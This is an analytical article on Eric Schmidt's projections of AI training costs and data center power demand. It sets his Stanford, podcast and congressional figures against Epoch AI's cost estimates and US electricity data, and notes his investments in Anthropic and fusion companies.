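# Eric Schmidt's projections of AI training costs and power demand

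## What did Schmidt say frontier AI would cost, and what was he counting?

Eric Schmidt is an American computer scientist, executive and investor who was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, according to *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail* (Smith, 2025). He later chaired a commission on AI that reported to Congress, and he has invested in many AI companies. He is often quoted on how much money and electricity the most capable AI systems will need, and he has a financial interest in the answer. *Eric Schmidt's path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* (Osmonbekov, 2026) traces his holding in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to 2021, when the company was valued at $461 million. Schmidt also co-founded a data center company, Bolt (Fortune, 2026).

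Schmidt's figures concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, which are usually those trained with the most computation. A developer produces such a model in a training run, a single very long computing job on thousands of chips working together. Developers run experiments before the training run, and customers use the model afterward. The industry uses "compute" to mean both computation and the hardware that supplies it.

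Much of the confusion about Schmidt's numbers comes from mixing two ways of pricing a training run. Capital cost is the full price of buying the chips and building the data center, which then serves many training runs and many users. Amortized training cost is the share of the hardware's price that one run uses up, plus the energy for that run.

The amortized cost of a training run can be far lower than the capital cost of the cluster, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a cluster of chips and its building, and expects both to last four years. (Buildings last longer than chips, but a single lifespan keeps the example simple.) It trains one model on the entire cluster for 60 days. Four years is 1,461 days, so each day uses up about $6.8 million of the purchase price, and the run uses up about $411 million. If the cluster draws 200 megawatts throughout and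 power costs $70 per megawatt-hour, electricity adds about $20 million. The amortized cost is then roughly $430 million, about one twenty-third of the capital cost. For the other 1,401 days, the cluster trains other models or answers customers' questions.

Electricity has a similar pair of units. A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of energy use equal to one billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of energy, and a constant draw of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh in a year. The 60-day run in the example draws 0.2 GW and uses about 0.29 TWh.

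### The Stanford talk

Schmidt's best-known dollar figures come from a guest appearance in Econ 295/CS323, a Stanford class that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson taught in spring 2024. The syllabus, *The AI Awakening* (Brynjolfsson, 2024), lists Schmidt for Tuesday, April 9, under the title "The Age of AI". The recording fits that date, since someone in the room says that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman will speak in two weeks, and Hoffman was scheduled for April 23.

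Stanford posted the video on YouTube on August 13, and it had more than 40,000 views by the next day (Royle, 2024). It was then taken down at Schmidt's request, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Ex-Google CEO Schmidt advised students to steal TikTok’s IP*. The controversy was over his remark that Google had put work-life balance ahead of winning. Schmidt told the Wall Street Journal that he had misspoken about Google's work hours, an apology that did not concern the cost figures. Because the video appeared so late, some of the coverage treated the talk as new. Hetzner (2024), in *Google’s ex-CEO isn’t licensed to give financial advice*, dated it to mid-August, when the figures were already four months old.

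Surviving transcripts of the recording include one on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, which runs the session together without naming the speakers. uithub's *The Age of AI* is a separate transcription, and the two agree on every figure relevant here. The interviewer asked where AI was going in the next year or two. Schmidt answered that the gap between the frontier models, of which he counted three, and everybody else seemed to be growing. He said big companies were telling him they needed $10 billion, $20 billion, $50 billion, $100 billion. A mention of Stargate followed, at $100 billion. Stargate was at the time the reported name of a supercomputer that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning. Schmidt then said his friend Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, believed "it's going to take about $300 billion, maybe more".

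Schmidt was repeating other people's figures for both the range and the $300 billion. The range is what companies told an investor they needed, and companies that are raising money have some reason to name large sums. The $300 billion is Schmidt's report of what Altman believed. Schmidt himself added a calculation of the energy required, which he said he had described to Altman. He had then gone to the White House to say that the United States should become "best friends with Canada", because Canada has a lot of hydropower and the US did not have enough power of its own.

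A third version, Scraps from the Loft's *The Impact of AI Advancements*, labels the speakers but also includes remarks by a commentator who was replaying the video, which are easy to mistake for Schmidt's. The commentator, not Schmidt, says there isn't enough energy to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). The commentator also gives the figure of about a trillion dollars invested in AI against $30 billion in revenue.

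Scraps from the Loft attributes the talk's line about "these $100 billion, $300 billion data centers" to the interviewer, along with the mention of Stargate, though people tend to quote the line as Schmidt's. The unlabelled transcripts can't settle who said it, but the interviewer label is probably right. In both of them, the next words are "Well, and by the way", followed by a reference back to what Schmidt had said earlier about Nvidia's software, which sounds like Schmidt replying to someone else.

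### What the money was for

Altman's "it" is ambiguous, and writers have interpreted it differently. Hetzner, in Fortune, took the $300 billion to be the cost of developing AGI. Birmingham (2024), in *Ex-Google chief Eric Schmidt says AI's impact over two years will be profound*, took it to be the amount OpenAI needs as a company. The figure could also be the price of one data center or one training run.

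The training run is the hardest of these to defend. Schmidt describes training in the talk (six months of preparation, six of training, six of fine-tuning) but gives no price for it. He jokes instead that if $300 billion is all going to go to Nvidia, the students know what to do in the stock market. Money that goes to Nvidia buys chips, which remain after the run ends. Six months is an eighth of a four-year hardware life, so a run with an amortized cost of $300 billion would need a cluster worth about $2.4 trillion, and nobody in the room was discussing anything of that size.

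There is little textual support for AGI either, since Schmidt doesn't mention it in the passage about money. Altman may well have had it in mind, because building AGI is OpenAI's stated aim, but Schmidt doesn't report that he did.

That leaves data centers and company capital, which overlap. If the interviewer spoke the line about "$100 billion, $300 billion data centers", Schmidt only let it pass without objection, which is weaker than saying it. But later in the session Schmidt himself says that large companies dominate because of "who has the capital to build these data centers". He also tells the students to ask Hoffman about Inflection, an AI start-up Hoffman had co-founded that ended up largely inside Microsoft. Schmidt says its founders decided they couldn't raise "the tens of billions of dollars". That sum is for a whole company, and it is at the lower end of the range he had given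 about half an hour earlier.

Schmidt's words best fit the capital a company would have to raise to build data centers and fill them with chips. He didn't specify there how many data centers, or over how many years. The period matters because $300 billion over two years is five times as much per year as the same amount over ten.

Schmidt's figures soon looked plausible as capital spending. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the combined capital expenditures of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, with a projected $800 billion or more in 2026, an average of at least $160 billion per company. Those totals cover everything the five companies build, not only what they build for frontier models, so they show that firms can raise such sums but not that any one model needs them.

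In April 2024, Schmidt doubted that all the money would be earned back. He told the class that there was a belief in the market that inventing intelligence has "infinite return", but that a company that takes in $50 billion of capital has to earn an awful lot from intelligence to repay it. He thought "some huge investment bubble" was probable, and that things would then sort themselves out, as they had in the past.

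### Fifty billion dollars per gigawatt

In his other remarks on cost, Schmidt also mostly counts hardware. In an undated Bloomberg interview included in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI capital requirements*, he says that a new AI company needs 10,000 or 20,000 Nvidia chips at $40,000 each. The chips would cost $400 million to $800 million before any training began.

A non-exhaustive search of Schmidt's talks and interviews found only one remark that gives a cost for training a single model. He made it at a conference held by the software company Databricks, probably in 2023, and Tan quotes it in *Intelligence business to become US$40 trillion business*. Schmidt said that frontier models then cost around $100 million to train and that "there are people who believe" this would rise to a billion. He was again passing on other people's expectations. The search found no remark in which he put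 the cost of one training run in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

In July 2025, Schmidt discussed the promise of a 1 GW data center and remarked that the economics were unproven (Moonshots Podcast, *moonshots ep183 eric schmidt superintelligence transcript*, 2025). He said that $50 billion of capital, depreciated over three or four years, means $10 billion or $15 billion a year "just to handle the infrastructure". (He was rounding down from $12.5 billion and $16.7 billion.) By the same method, a training run that occupied the whole facility for two months would account for between $2 billion and $3 billion, far less than $50 billion.

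Schmidt gave an explicit rate in March 2026, when he spoke with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis at the Abundance Summit. In the transcript from The Singju Post (2026), he said a gigawatt of power corresponds to "about $50 billion of hardware, software, data centers", though he added that this depends on what numbers you use. He then multiplied by a hundred: "Can we raise $5 trillion over five years? Yeah." That would mean a trillion dollars and 20 GW a year, and he thought America's financiers could find the money. Some people expected a bubble within six to nine months, but he said there was "no sign of this", because he kept asking friends in the industry when progress from added scale would slow down and hadn't seen it happen yet. Continued progress doesn't resolve the worry he raised at Stanford, which was whether the revenue would ever cover the capital.

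investingLive (2026) reported that Schmidt argued in May that capital, more than energy, is the true constraint on AI. He again put the cost at $50 billion per gigawatt, or about half a trillion dollars for 10 GW. This seems to conflict with the July 2025 podcast, where he said that AI's natural limit is electricity. The two claims may be compatible if he had different countries in mind. In May he said that the United States can borrow enough to finance the build-out but Europe can't, so the limit would be electricity in the United States and money nearly everywhere else.

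Schmidt's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt is fairly close for a round number given in a stage conversation. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 1 GW AI campus costs about $41 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment and one-third for real estate and power infrastructure. Schmidt's figure is about a fifth higher and includes "software", though it is unclear what he meant by that. Van Nieuwerburgh's split also suggests that Schmidt's joke about Nvidia overstated the company's share. About $200 billion of the $300 billion in construction would buy equipment, and not all of that equipment would come from Nvidia.

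With a price per gigawatt, the Stanford sums turn into power:

| Sum in the 2024 talk | Whose figure | GW at Schmidt's $50 billion | GW at Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Companies, via Schmidt | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| $20 billion | Companies, via Schmidt | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| $50 billion | Companies, via Schmidt | 1 | 1.2 |
| $100 billion | Companies, via Schmidt | 2 | 2.4 |
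| $300 billion | Altman, via Schmidt | 6 | 7.3 |

At $50 billion per gigawatt, $100 billion buys 2 GW and $300 billion buys 6 GW. Drawing 6 GW continuously for a year would use about 53 TWh.

This conversion applies a 2026 rate to 2024 figures. The cost of a gigawatt depends on the price of chips and how much power each one draws, and both change with every generation of hardware. If a gigawatt cost less in 2024, the same money would have bought more gigawatts than the table shows. The conversion is also valid only if the sums are capital costs, as the wording of the talk suggests. Schmidt's own energy calculation from that spring could have served as a check, but he gave the class no figure from it, in gigawatts or terawatt-hours.

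## What does Epoch AI estimate that training costs, and how far is that from Schmidt's figures?

Schmidt has commented only once on the price of a single training run, putting it at around $100 million. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, has estimated the cost of training individual models. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They started with a database of 796 notable models and kept the 276 released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 that had training compute estimates. From those, they selected the 41 that were among the ten models trained with the most compute when they were released.

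### Three ways to price one model

Developers rarely publish what a run cost, so the method that Cottier and colleagues prefer works up from the hardware. They looked up the price of the chip, then added the rest of the server and about 23% for the networking that links servers together. Google doesn't sell its own AI chips, called TPUs, so for those they estimated a cost to Google of about $5,000 each. Next they marked the hardware down for age. Newer chips do more for the same money, and the study assumes that old ones lose value at the same pace, about 28% a year. The training run then bears the value that its chips lose while it lasts:

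amortized hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Chip-hours are the number of chips times the hours they run, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate of depreciation. (The study gives the rate as 0.14 orders of magnitude, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. Multiplying by the natural logarithm of 10 gives 0.32.)

For example, a chip that costs $30,000, including its share of the server and network, would be worth about $21,700 if it were a year old when training started, and would lose about $1,700 over a 90-day run. Ten thousand such chips would add $17 million to the cost of the run, though they cost $300 million to buy. Electricity is an additional cost, equal to the energy that the servers and their cooling use multiplied by the industrial price of power.

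This method puts the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at $40 million, and that of Gemini Ultra, which Google announced that December, at $30 million. Gemini Ultra cost less despite using more than twice as much compute, mostly because Google gets its own chips cheaply. The hardware that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, twenty times the amortized cost of the run. On average across the models, AI chips account for 44% of the amortized cost, other server components for 29%, networking for 17% and energy for 9%.

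The second, simpler method multiplies the chip-hours by the cloud rental price for that kind of chip at the time. Its results are about twice as high as the first method's on average. If GPT-4 is typical, renting the chips for its training run would have cost around $80 million. The gap should be wider for Gemini Ultra, because a rental price includes Google's profit margin and the first method's price for TPUs mostly leaves it out. Cottier and colleagues expect the rental method to overestimate costs, since the big developers own their hardware or negotiate private deals.

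The third method covers the whole development of a model, including experiments, failed attempts and the pay of the researchers and engineers. Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models, among them GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They estimated that development takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final run, with a median of 2.2. For GPT-4, that brings the hardware cost to $90 million. Across the four models, hardware makes up 47–64% of the total, staff pay (including company shares) 29–49%, and energy 2–6%. This implies that GPT-4 cost between $140 million and $190 million to develop. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, 49%. Applying the median factor to its $30 million run gives $66 million of compute and a total of about $130 million.

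Schmidt's $100 million falls inside this spread, and there is no sign that he was exaggerating when he priced one model.

### From $1 billion to $300 billion

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The rental method gives nearly the same rate, 2.5. Excluding models trained on TPUs, whose prices are the least certain, raises the growth rate to about 3. The team's summary of an earlier version of the study, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), covers 45 models and gives the same central estimate of 2.4.

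At that rate, the most expensive training run would pass $1 billion around the start of 2027. A cost of $40 million in March 2023 that multiplies by 2.4 each year would grow about 28-fold (2.4^3.8) in the 3.8 years to January 2027, reaching $1.1 billion.

The same trend shows how long a single run would take to reach the sums Schmidt quoted at Stanford. The number of years is the logarithm of the increase divided by the logarithm of the growth factor. Starting from $1 billion:

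| Growth per year | Years to $10 billion | Years to $100 billion | Years to $300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times (low end of the interval) | 3.3 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| 2.4 times (central estimate) | 2.6 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| 2.9 times (high end) | 2.2 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

If a run costs $1 billion at the start of 2027, the central estimate puts the first $10 billion run in the second half of 2029, the first $100 billion run in spring 2032 and the first $300 billion run in mid-2033. At the two ends of the interval, the first $300 billion run would come in spring 2032 or early 2035.

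The interval reflects uncertainty about past growth, not about whether growth will continue, so the later columns are doubtful. At GPT-4's twenty-to-one ratio of hardware cost to amortized cost, a run with an amortized cost of $100 billion would need $2 trillion of hardware, though a longer run would need less. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that global capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and argues that the leading developers can't keep quadrupling their compute for many more years unless AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. So $10 billion for one run by about 2030 is a modest extension of the trend, but $300 billion would require the trend to continue well past the point where Josh You expects it to slow.

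### Estimates since the study

Epoch AI's table of training costs lists Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the most expensive run, at $500 million in 2023 dollars. A separate Epoch AI analysis estimates $490 million by two methods. The first multiplies 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip by a rental price of about $2 an hour. The second adds the depreciation of purchased chips to the price of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Grok 4 cost about twelve times as much as GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier, so the cost grew by a factor of 3.0 a year.

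No costlier run seems to have been added to the database in the following year. Poleg's chart of record training costs, in *The price of the frontier*, runs to July 2026 and still shows roughly a tenfold rise since GPT-4.

The table doesn't show that costs have stopped rising, because it contains no Anthropic models, no OpenAI model after GPT-4 and no Google model after Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024. You writes in the Epoch AI newsletter that data on closed frontier models have been limited since early 2025. Grok 4 has the highest estimate partly because xAI said enough about its hardware for Epoch AI to make one, though Epoch AI warns that the company's statements are often vague. The $500 million is best read as a minimum for the most expensive training run to date.

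The growth rate of training costs has also become less certain. The table's page still gives 2.4 times a year, but Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on November 5, gives 3.5. The two rates probably describe different sets of models, since the dashboard's figure for compute covers frontier language models since 2020, while the older rate goes back to 2016 and includes systems for vision and games. The higher rate is consistent with the dashboard's other figures. Training compute grows by a factor of 5 each year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49, which implies that costs grow by a factor of about 3.4.

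If costs grow 3.5 times a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $10 billion in 1.8 years, $100 billion in 3.7 years and $300 billion in 4.6 years. Projecting Grok 4's cost forward to December 2026 gives $1.7 billion at the older growth rate and $2.9 billion at the newer one. If either estimate is right, a training run has already cost more than $1 billion, some months ahead of the 2024 forecast.

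Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate for models trained on chips that are for sale, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. For models trained on TPUs, the range is 0.2 to 5 times. They could check only two models against known costs, and their preferred method gave too low a figure for both. The training log of Meta's OPT-175B implies a cost of $1.98 million, compared with an amortized estimate of $700,000 and a rental estimate of $1.5 million. The method also leaves out the cost of the data center building and of buying training data. The true costs may therefore well be higher than the estimates, perhaps by a factor of two or three, but tripling a $500 million estimate gives only $1.5 billion, far below $100 billion.

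### The money outside the final run

A more serious limitation is that the final run has become a poor guide to what a frontier model costs. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three developers in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Final runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The latter two are much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and unreleased models. You, the Epoch AI researcher, told Transformer that companies were putting a lot of compute into finding out "which training recipes work best" (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*).

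Spending on final training runs and spending on research and development can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, while its spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI had shifted its effort to post-training, the refinement that follows a model's first long pass over its training data. New post-training techniques could match the same performance with roughly a tenth of the compute for that first pass, but they took a lot of experimenting to get right. It is also unclear whether the cost of a small model should include the cost of training a larger model used to write its training data.

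Companies' total compute bills avoid these problems because they include all compute spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $7 billion on compute in 2024: $5 billion on research and development and $1.8 billion on serving users. About $500 million of the research and development spending, or 7% of the total bill, went to the final training runs of all its released models. These numbers are based on investor documents that journalists saw and a guess about how OpenAI spreads some costs over time. In 2025 the bill was about $16 billion, and according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development and serving users. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

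Anthropic's spending started lower and has grown faster. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving users. The 2026 figures are firmer because they come from Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in the first half of the year, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes in *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. That is a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The quarterly figure is consistent with two other reports. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, puts compute at 58%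 of revenue, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion, which together imply about $9.9 billion.

These bills give a rough check on the cost of a current run. If Anthropic spends 7% of its compute budget on final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, those runs would cost nearly $3 billion a year at the third-quarter pace, spread across all the models it releases. The share may have changed a good deal since 2024, but the result is in line with the $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion obtained by extrapolating from Grok 4's cost, and it makes a hidden $10 billion run unlikely.

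### Schmidt's sums against four kinds of cost

Data centers and long-term spending commitments involve larger sums. Epoch AI estimates that a typical 1 GW data center, including its chips, costs $38 billion up front, about a quarter less than Schmidt's rate of $50 billion. It estimates $35 billion for the site of about 1.1 GW that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Anthropic's amended filing discloses $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments over many years, which Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) describes as compute commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments falls outside that total.

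The table shows three of the dollar figures from Schmidt's Stanford talk, each divided by a recent example of the same kind of cost. A ratio near 1 means the two amounts are close.

| What the money buys | Recent example | $10 billion | $100 billion | $300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run, amortized | $0.5 billion (Grok 4, 2025) | 20 | 200 | 600 |
| One large data center and its hardware | $35 billion (New Carlisle) | 0.3 | 3 | 9 |
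| One company's compute for a year | $50 billion (OpenAI, 2026) | 0.2 | 2 | 6 |
| One company's multi-year build-out | $895 billion (Anthropic, 2026) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

All the figures are too high for the cost of a training run, by roughly one to three orders of magnitude. Altman's $300 billion is about 100 times the cost of a $2.9 billion run, the higher projection for December 2026. The companies' range of $10 billion to $100 billion fits the cost of a single data center or a year's compute fairly well. Altman's figure is several times too high for either and fits only the cost of a build-out over several years.

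Schmidt's figures matched spending less closely when he spoke in April 2024, at least for OpenAI. Even his lowest figure was larger than the cost of the hardware behind GPT-4, about $0.8 billion, and OpenAI's compute bill for all of 2024, which would be about $7 billion. But the companies were describing future needs, and OpenAI's planned compute bill for 2026 is in the middle of the range they gave.

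On April 12, three days after Schmidt's class, the New York Times published an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Cottier and colleagues cite it for his forecast that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single training run in 2024 and up to $10 billion on one within the next two years. So far, his forecast looks too high. OpenAI's final runs from that period cost about $500 million in total, and the largest run with a public estimate is still a twentieth of $10 billion. However, Amodei knows what Anthropic's own runs cost, and outsiders don't.

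Schmidt's lowest figure therefore matches the top of the range that a laboratory leader was publicly predicting for one training run. His higher figures were well above that, which is another reason to think that the companies and Altman were describing something bigger than a single run. OpenAI's later spending gives an idea of what that might be. At the $50 billion a year that Brockman described, the company would spend $300 billion in six years, and much sooner if its bill keeps tripling.

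## What did Schmidt tell Congress about power, and do his numbers fit together?

Schmidt has been more specific about electricity than about money, and he gave his most specific figures to Congress. He testified before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on April 9, 2025, a year after his Stanford class. He appeared as chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonpartisan organization he founded in 2021 to strengthen American competitiveness in AI. The committee's chairman, Kentucky Republican Brett Guthrie, said the hearing grew out of a presentation Schmidt had given at the Library of Congress.

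Schmidt submitted a written statement, then spoke for about five minutes and took questions for several hours. The gigawatt forecasts that people quote all come from his spoken testimony.

### The prepared text and the spoken statement

In *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, Schmidt (2025) wrote that discussions were under way for data centers of 1 to 5 GW, "even up to 10", and that such facilities cost "tens of billions in hardware alone". He also wrote that the future of computation could require "potentially 100x more energy", but he gave no baseline or date for that figure. The testimony includes no forecast of national power demand.

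The price of "tens of billions" fits only the small end of that range. At Schmidt's later rate of $50 billion per gigawatt, with two-thirds going to hardware, as Van Nieuwerburgh estimates, a 10 GW site would need about $330 billion of hardware. The hardware cost would reach $100 billion at around 3 GW.

Schmidt went further when he spoke than he had in writing. According to the official transcript, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), he said that "people are planning" 10 GW data centers, a size he had given in writing as the top of a range under discussion. He asked how many nuclear plants, at 1 GW each, the country could build in a year.

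Schmidt then made two claims about the whole country. He said that "many people" think the industry's share of electricity will go "from 3 percent to 99 percent of total generation", and then that data centers will need an additional 29 GW by 2027 and "67 more gigawatts by 2030". He introduced the second claim as one of the estimates he thought most likely, so he was endorsing someone else's forecast.

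He didn't say whose forecast it was, and it did not appear in several searches. The committee added to the hearing record a report on electricity and AI from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. CSIS (2025) lists seven forecasts of data center demand, but none of them has 29 or 67 GW. The nearest number is 68 GW, which is a forecast of the total for AI data centers worldwide in 2027, not of growth in the United States by 2030. Schmidt's two numbers may come from a private forecast, or someone may have subtracted one year's total from another's.

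Schmidt's "67 more" most naturally means 67 GW on top of the 29, which adds up to 96 GW by 2030. It could also mean 67 GW more than in 2025, with the 29 included. His later figures of 90 and 92 GW favor the first reading.

### From 3 percent to 99 percent

At full power all year, 96 GW of data centers would use 841 TWh, though actual use would be somewhat lower because they don't run at that level constantly. Orrerie's *The Power Bill* puts the US electricity total at a record 4,097 TWh in 2024, with about 4,283 TWh forecast for 2026. The extra demand would be about a fifth of either total.

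To compare Schmidt's claims, it helps to start them all from the same place. The table takes his 3 percent as the present share, which is 123 TWh of the 2024 total, and assumes that everyone else's use stays where it was. (David Turk, a former deputy energy secretary, told the same hearing that the share was already 4.4 percent in 2023, but the choice makes little difference here.)

| Schmidt's figure | Data centers' use per year | Multiple of present use | Share of US electricity |
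|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent, the starting point | 123 TWh | 1 | 3% |
| 29 GW more by 2027 | 377 TWh | 3 | 9% |
| 96 GW more by 2030 | 964 TWh | 8 | 20% |
| "100x more energy", undated | 12,300 TWh | 100 | 76% |
| 99 percent of total generation | 393,000 TWh | 3,200 | 99% |

Data centers can't reach 99 percent of the country's electricity use on any timescale relevant to the hearing. If homes, factories and offices kept using what they use now, the country would have to generate almost a hundred times as much electricity. If total generation stayed flat, data centers would have to take nearly all of it from everyone else. Even then, their demand would have to grow by about 450 GW, almost five times the figure in Schmidt's next sentence, so the two claims can't both describe 2030.

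Schmidt gave no date for the 99 percent figure and attributed it to other people, so he didn't strictly contradict himself. But he told legislators that many people hold this forecast, and he didn't suggest that he found it odd.

Schmidt may have meant 9 percent. WRI, an environmental research group, cites a 2024 paper from the Electric Power Research Institute that projected data centers would use between 4.6 and 9.1 percent of US electricity by 2030. Later in the hearing, Rick Allen, a Georgia Republican, told Schmidt that data centers could consume "upwards of 9 percent" of the country's electricity in about 2030. Schmidt answered the question that followed without disputing the figure, which would be strange if he had meant 99 percent. He also stumbled over the sentence with the 99, and a speaker who says "nine" twice while correcting himself can sound as if he is saying "ninety-nine".

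All this is conjecture, and no correction from Schmidt or the committee turned up. Changing 99 percent to 9 would make an absurd claim reasonable, but his numbers still wouldn't agree. A rise from 3 to 9 percent almost exactly matches the first step of his preferred estimate, 29 GW by 2027. The full 96 GW would take the share to about 20 percent at full load, or 17 percent if the facilities averaged 80 percent of their maximum, which is about double the 9 percent.

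The press mostly repeated the 99 percent figure without checking it. Futurism's *Power Hungry* quoted Schmidt's sentence with the same figure but slightly different wording from the official transcript. TechBriefly's *AI could consume 99% electricity, ex-Google CEO warns* (2025) reported that AI could require 99 percent of the world's electricity, but Schmidt had said only "total generation", in a passage about American power plants and data centers.

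### How 96 became a shortage of 92

Schmidt rounded his estimate during the hearing. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, asked him to repeat what he had said about gigawatts and nuclear plants. He said the country has roughly 90 nuclear plants of about 1 GW each and would need "90 gigawatts in the next 3 to 5 years" to keep its lead. When she asked whether that was for AI data centers, he said, "For the United States." He called the scale of construction "insane".

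He attributed the expected demand to AI's shift from chatbots, which turn language into language, to reasoning systems, which go back and forth over a problem thousands of times. He said these systems discover new things but are less efficient than human brains.

Schmidt's reply was less clear than the opening statement because he didn't say whether the 90 GW was growth or a total, although his comparison only makes sense if it was growth. Broadband Breakfast's *Schmidt Warns Congress* (2025) inserted "an additional" in brackets when it quoted him that day. The deadline was also looser, since three to five years from April 2025 is anywhere from 2028 to 2030.

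The later versions stay close to 96 in size:

| Occasion | Figure | What he called it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statement, April 9, 2025 | 29 GW, then 67 GW more | Additional power that data centers will require |
| Answer to Ocasio-Cortez, same day | 90 GW | Power needed to keep the lead |
| TED talk, same week | 90 GW | Additional power needed |
| Podcast, July 2025 | 92 GW | Additional power needed |
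| March 2026 | 92 GW | A shortage, as given in his testimony |

Schmidt misremembered when he attributed the figure of 92 to his testimony, since it appears neither in his prepared text nor in anything he said at the hearing. It might come from a revised estimate. The change from 96 to 90 to 92 is harmless in conversation because it is smaller than the uncertainty in any forecast of this kind.

The change from need to shortage matters more. Additional demand is growth in the power that data centers use, and a shortage is the part of that growth that supply fails to meet. If demand rises by 96 GW and the country adds 80 GW that can serve it, the shortage is 16 GW. The shortage would reach 92 GW only if almost no power were added or freed up for data centers in the whole period. In April 2025, Schmidt said that a crisis was coming and that supply had to grow quickly, but he didn't forecast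 so little new supply or say how large the shortage would be.

### What he asked for, and why China came into it

Schmidt asked the committee for "energy in all forms, renewable, nonrenewable, whatever", and wanted it quickly. He expected most of the near-term supply to come from natural gas and renewables, including gas plants that run when demand peaks. He said new transmission lines take an average of 18 years to put in place, and that the federal government should find ways to preempt the rules that slow them down. He called the waits to connect new power plants to the grid "crazy", because the developers already have the money. He also wanted faster permits for small modular reactors, which are compact nuclear plants that factories could make in volume. He said even a "fast" approval takes 12 years.

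Much of this can't be ready in time to meet the demand he forecast. A transmission line that began in April 2025 and took the average 18 years would open in 2043. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, told the hearing that a gas plant now took five years, largely because turbines were scarce, while solar could be ready within one. Schmidt agreed that the turbine backlog would hurt. By his own figures, the 29 GW due by 2027 would have to come mostly from solar power, batteries and existing or nearly finished plants. He did recommend some quick measures, including buying the solar panels that China was allegedly selling below cost and keeping power plants open while they were still economic, although he thought gas should eventually replace coal.

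Schmidt wrote that the government should make fusion power a national priority, and he told the committee that several companies expected to demonstrate it by roughly 2030. But he didn't expect it to be abundant until 2040 to 2045.

Schmidt argued that the need for power was urgent because of China. He told the committee that the industry believed superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans, could arrive within a decade, and that he worried more about China getting there first than about Taiwan. A six-month lead sounds small, he told Randy Weber of Texas, but at that point "the slope of innovation is near vertical", so the follower can almost never catch up. China has very large power supplies and doesn't have America's power problem, so the United States could lose the lead for good if it runs short of electricity.

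That argument assumes that power decides the race, but some of the evidence at the hearing suggested otherwise. Schmidt said that China had plenty of electricity but was still slightly behind, and that export restrictions on chips were intended to slow it down. He also said that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had matched some of the top models. Ocasio-Cortez noted that DeepSeek had reported using 50 to 75 percent less energy. If better methods can save that much, a forecast in gigawatts depends on how quickly developers find them and whether they use the saved energy for larger models. Schmidt did not state an assumption about either when he gave his estimate.

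### His interests, and the charge of lobbying

Schmidt had money in several businesses that his testimony touched on, and he told the committee about some of them. He said he had invested in Commonwealth Fusion, a company that grew out of MIT, and that he chaired a competitor on the West Coast. He didn't name the competitor or say when he had acquired either stake. The competitor was probably Pacific Fusion, because he described that company's pulsed method to the committee in some detail. Pacific Fusion is based in California and launched publicly in October 2024 with Schmidt among its backers.

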